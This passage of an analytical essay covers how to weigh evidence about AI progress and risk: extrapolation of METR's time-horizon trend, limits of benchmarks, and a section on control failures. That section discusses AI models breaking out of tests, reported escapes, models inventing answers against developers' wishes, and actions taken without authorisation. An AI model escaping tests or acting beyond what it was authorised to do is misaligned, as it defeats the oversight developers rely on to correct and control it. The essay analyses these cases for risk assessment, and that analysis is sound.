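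Later work mostly agrees. Wagenaar and Han Timmers found in 1978 that showing people more data points did not help them extrapolate exponential growth. In 2016 Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, who paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers, estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether. But a warning can help. In 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans were treating the spread of coronavirus as linear, and that telling them to avoid this mistake improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing.

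Someone could make this mistake with AI by expecting the horizon to rise by the same number of hours each year. If the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, it has risen by about 24 hours in the past year, from 2.7 to 27. Expecting the same rise again gives a forecast of 51 hours next year, when the trend implies 270. The public's forecasts described earlier, which put eight-hour tasks more than a decade away, fit the same pattern.

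The parallel is imperfect because Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants saw the series they were extrapolating, while most chatbot users have never seen METR's chart. These users see one product make a mistake at one moment, so they aren't misjudging a growth trend. Telling them about the trend might therefore help more than it helped those participants, though early dates for powerful AI did little to change people's views in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

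### What the time horizon leaves out

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, a computer can check the answers, and almost all concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and an expert on the project might need far less. In METR's follow-up research, AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

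AI's gains may be concentrated in tasks that are easy to check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is simple in mathematics and programming but hard where success is vague or slow to appear. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was mostly in those two fields and warned that it might not extend to others. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

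The figure also depends on how often you need the AI to succeed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a METR-style time horizon with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, an estimate built from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison relies on a horizon reconstructed from another index, and Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, but small corrections would not close a gap this large.

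The same OpenAI data look more impressive by a lower standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind. So an AI can finish nearly half of the jobs that take a person hours and still be dependable only on jobs that take a few minutes. Someone who uses it for the short jobs and someone who reads about the long ones will form very different opinions, both based on good evidence.

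Statisticians have questioned the time horizon scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the growth has been exponential. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI ability has no scale with equal units, as temperature does, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. The doubling time does seem to describe the data reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that it changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated, although the horizons could be off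 by a factor of 2.3.

How far this evidence should move a sceptic depends on how much more likely it is when AI is heading for dangerous ability than when it isn't. If growth this fast on software tasks is three times as likely, a sceptic whose estimate stands at 12.6% because of a persistent flaw should raise it to about 30%. If the gains mostly fail to carry over to messier work, the trend might be only 1.2 times as likely, and the estimate rises to about 15%. Much of the dispute between Naam and the people Naam criticises is about which ratio is closer to the truth. Coding and cybersecurity are also the skills a model would need to break out of a test, so the trend could matter for danger even if it never extended to philosophy.

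### What a control failure is evidence for

Capability failures give evidence about what AI can do, and control failures about whether developers can direct it, which is the second factor in the two-factor model of perceived danger.

| What happens | What it suggests about ability | What it suggests about control |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot miscounts letters | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| A serious flaw survives five generations | Progress may be slower than it looks | Developers may not know how to remove it |
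| A model invents an answer when it could have admitted ignorance | Little, since it may know a great deal else | It is not doing what its developers want |
| A model breaks out of a test | It has more skill than people may have assumed | The safeguards, or the training, were inadequate |

Hallucination can be a sign of weakness, as sceptics usually treat it, and also a sign that developers can't reliably get the behaviour they want. The second interpretation applies if a model could say "I don't know" but still guesses after years of work to stop it.

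Good behaviour can be as poor a guide to future AI as a silly mistake. A model's record of never trying to escape is little evidence about control if it lacked the skill to escape, because you would have seen the same record whether or not its training had worked.

### How alarm can overshoot

People can make the 20% mistake about control failures too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will fail to control very capable AI, and then reads that an AI has escaped. If they assume such an escape is 90% likely if developers will fail and 5% likely if they won't, their estimate rises to 67%.

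But developers run many tests, partly to provoke this kind of behaviour. Suppose they run 1,000, and each has a 0.2% chance of ending in an escape if developers are going to fail and a 0.1% chance if they aren't. The chance of at least one escape is then 86% if they are going to fail and 63% if they aren't, so news of one raises the estimated chance of failure only from 10% to about 13%. The headlines cover the escape but not the tests in which nothing happened.

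Nobody outside the companies knows which set of figures is more accurate. The reach of the July escape and the other developers' incidents are both reasons for a change of more than three points. If developers published how many tests they had run and how many had gone wrong, outsiders could calculate much of what they now have to guess.

A simpler error is to count the same evidence more than once. Ten articles about one AI escape, a film comparison and a warning from a chief executive who has read the same articles are mostly one piece of evidence. Anyone who treats each as new will end up far more worried than the event justifies. A sceptic who treats every shared screenshot of the same blunder as a new discovery makes the same mistake.

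Experts can also overcorrect their forecasts. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. In November METR's figure for the best public models was 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast may have been more accurate than the March correction.

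Steady growth can also stop. METR finds that an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line and sees no sign of a slowdown. But it notes that the early part of a curve that levels off looks just like an exponential one, so a chart can't rule out that growth will level off later.

Alarmed readers may also draw two conclusions from evidence that mainly supports one. In response to METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz said that a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the work of building better AI, less than a year away, and that the likely result would be everyone's death. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the claims that this reading combines. Davidson updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage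 of computing power could still slow research after AI had taken over the labour. Neither claim addresses whether people could control the result. Anthropic's research speed is weak evidence on that question, and the record of what its models do without authorisation would be much better evidence.
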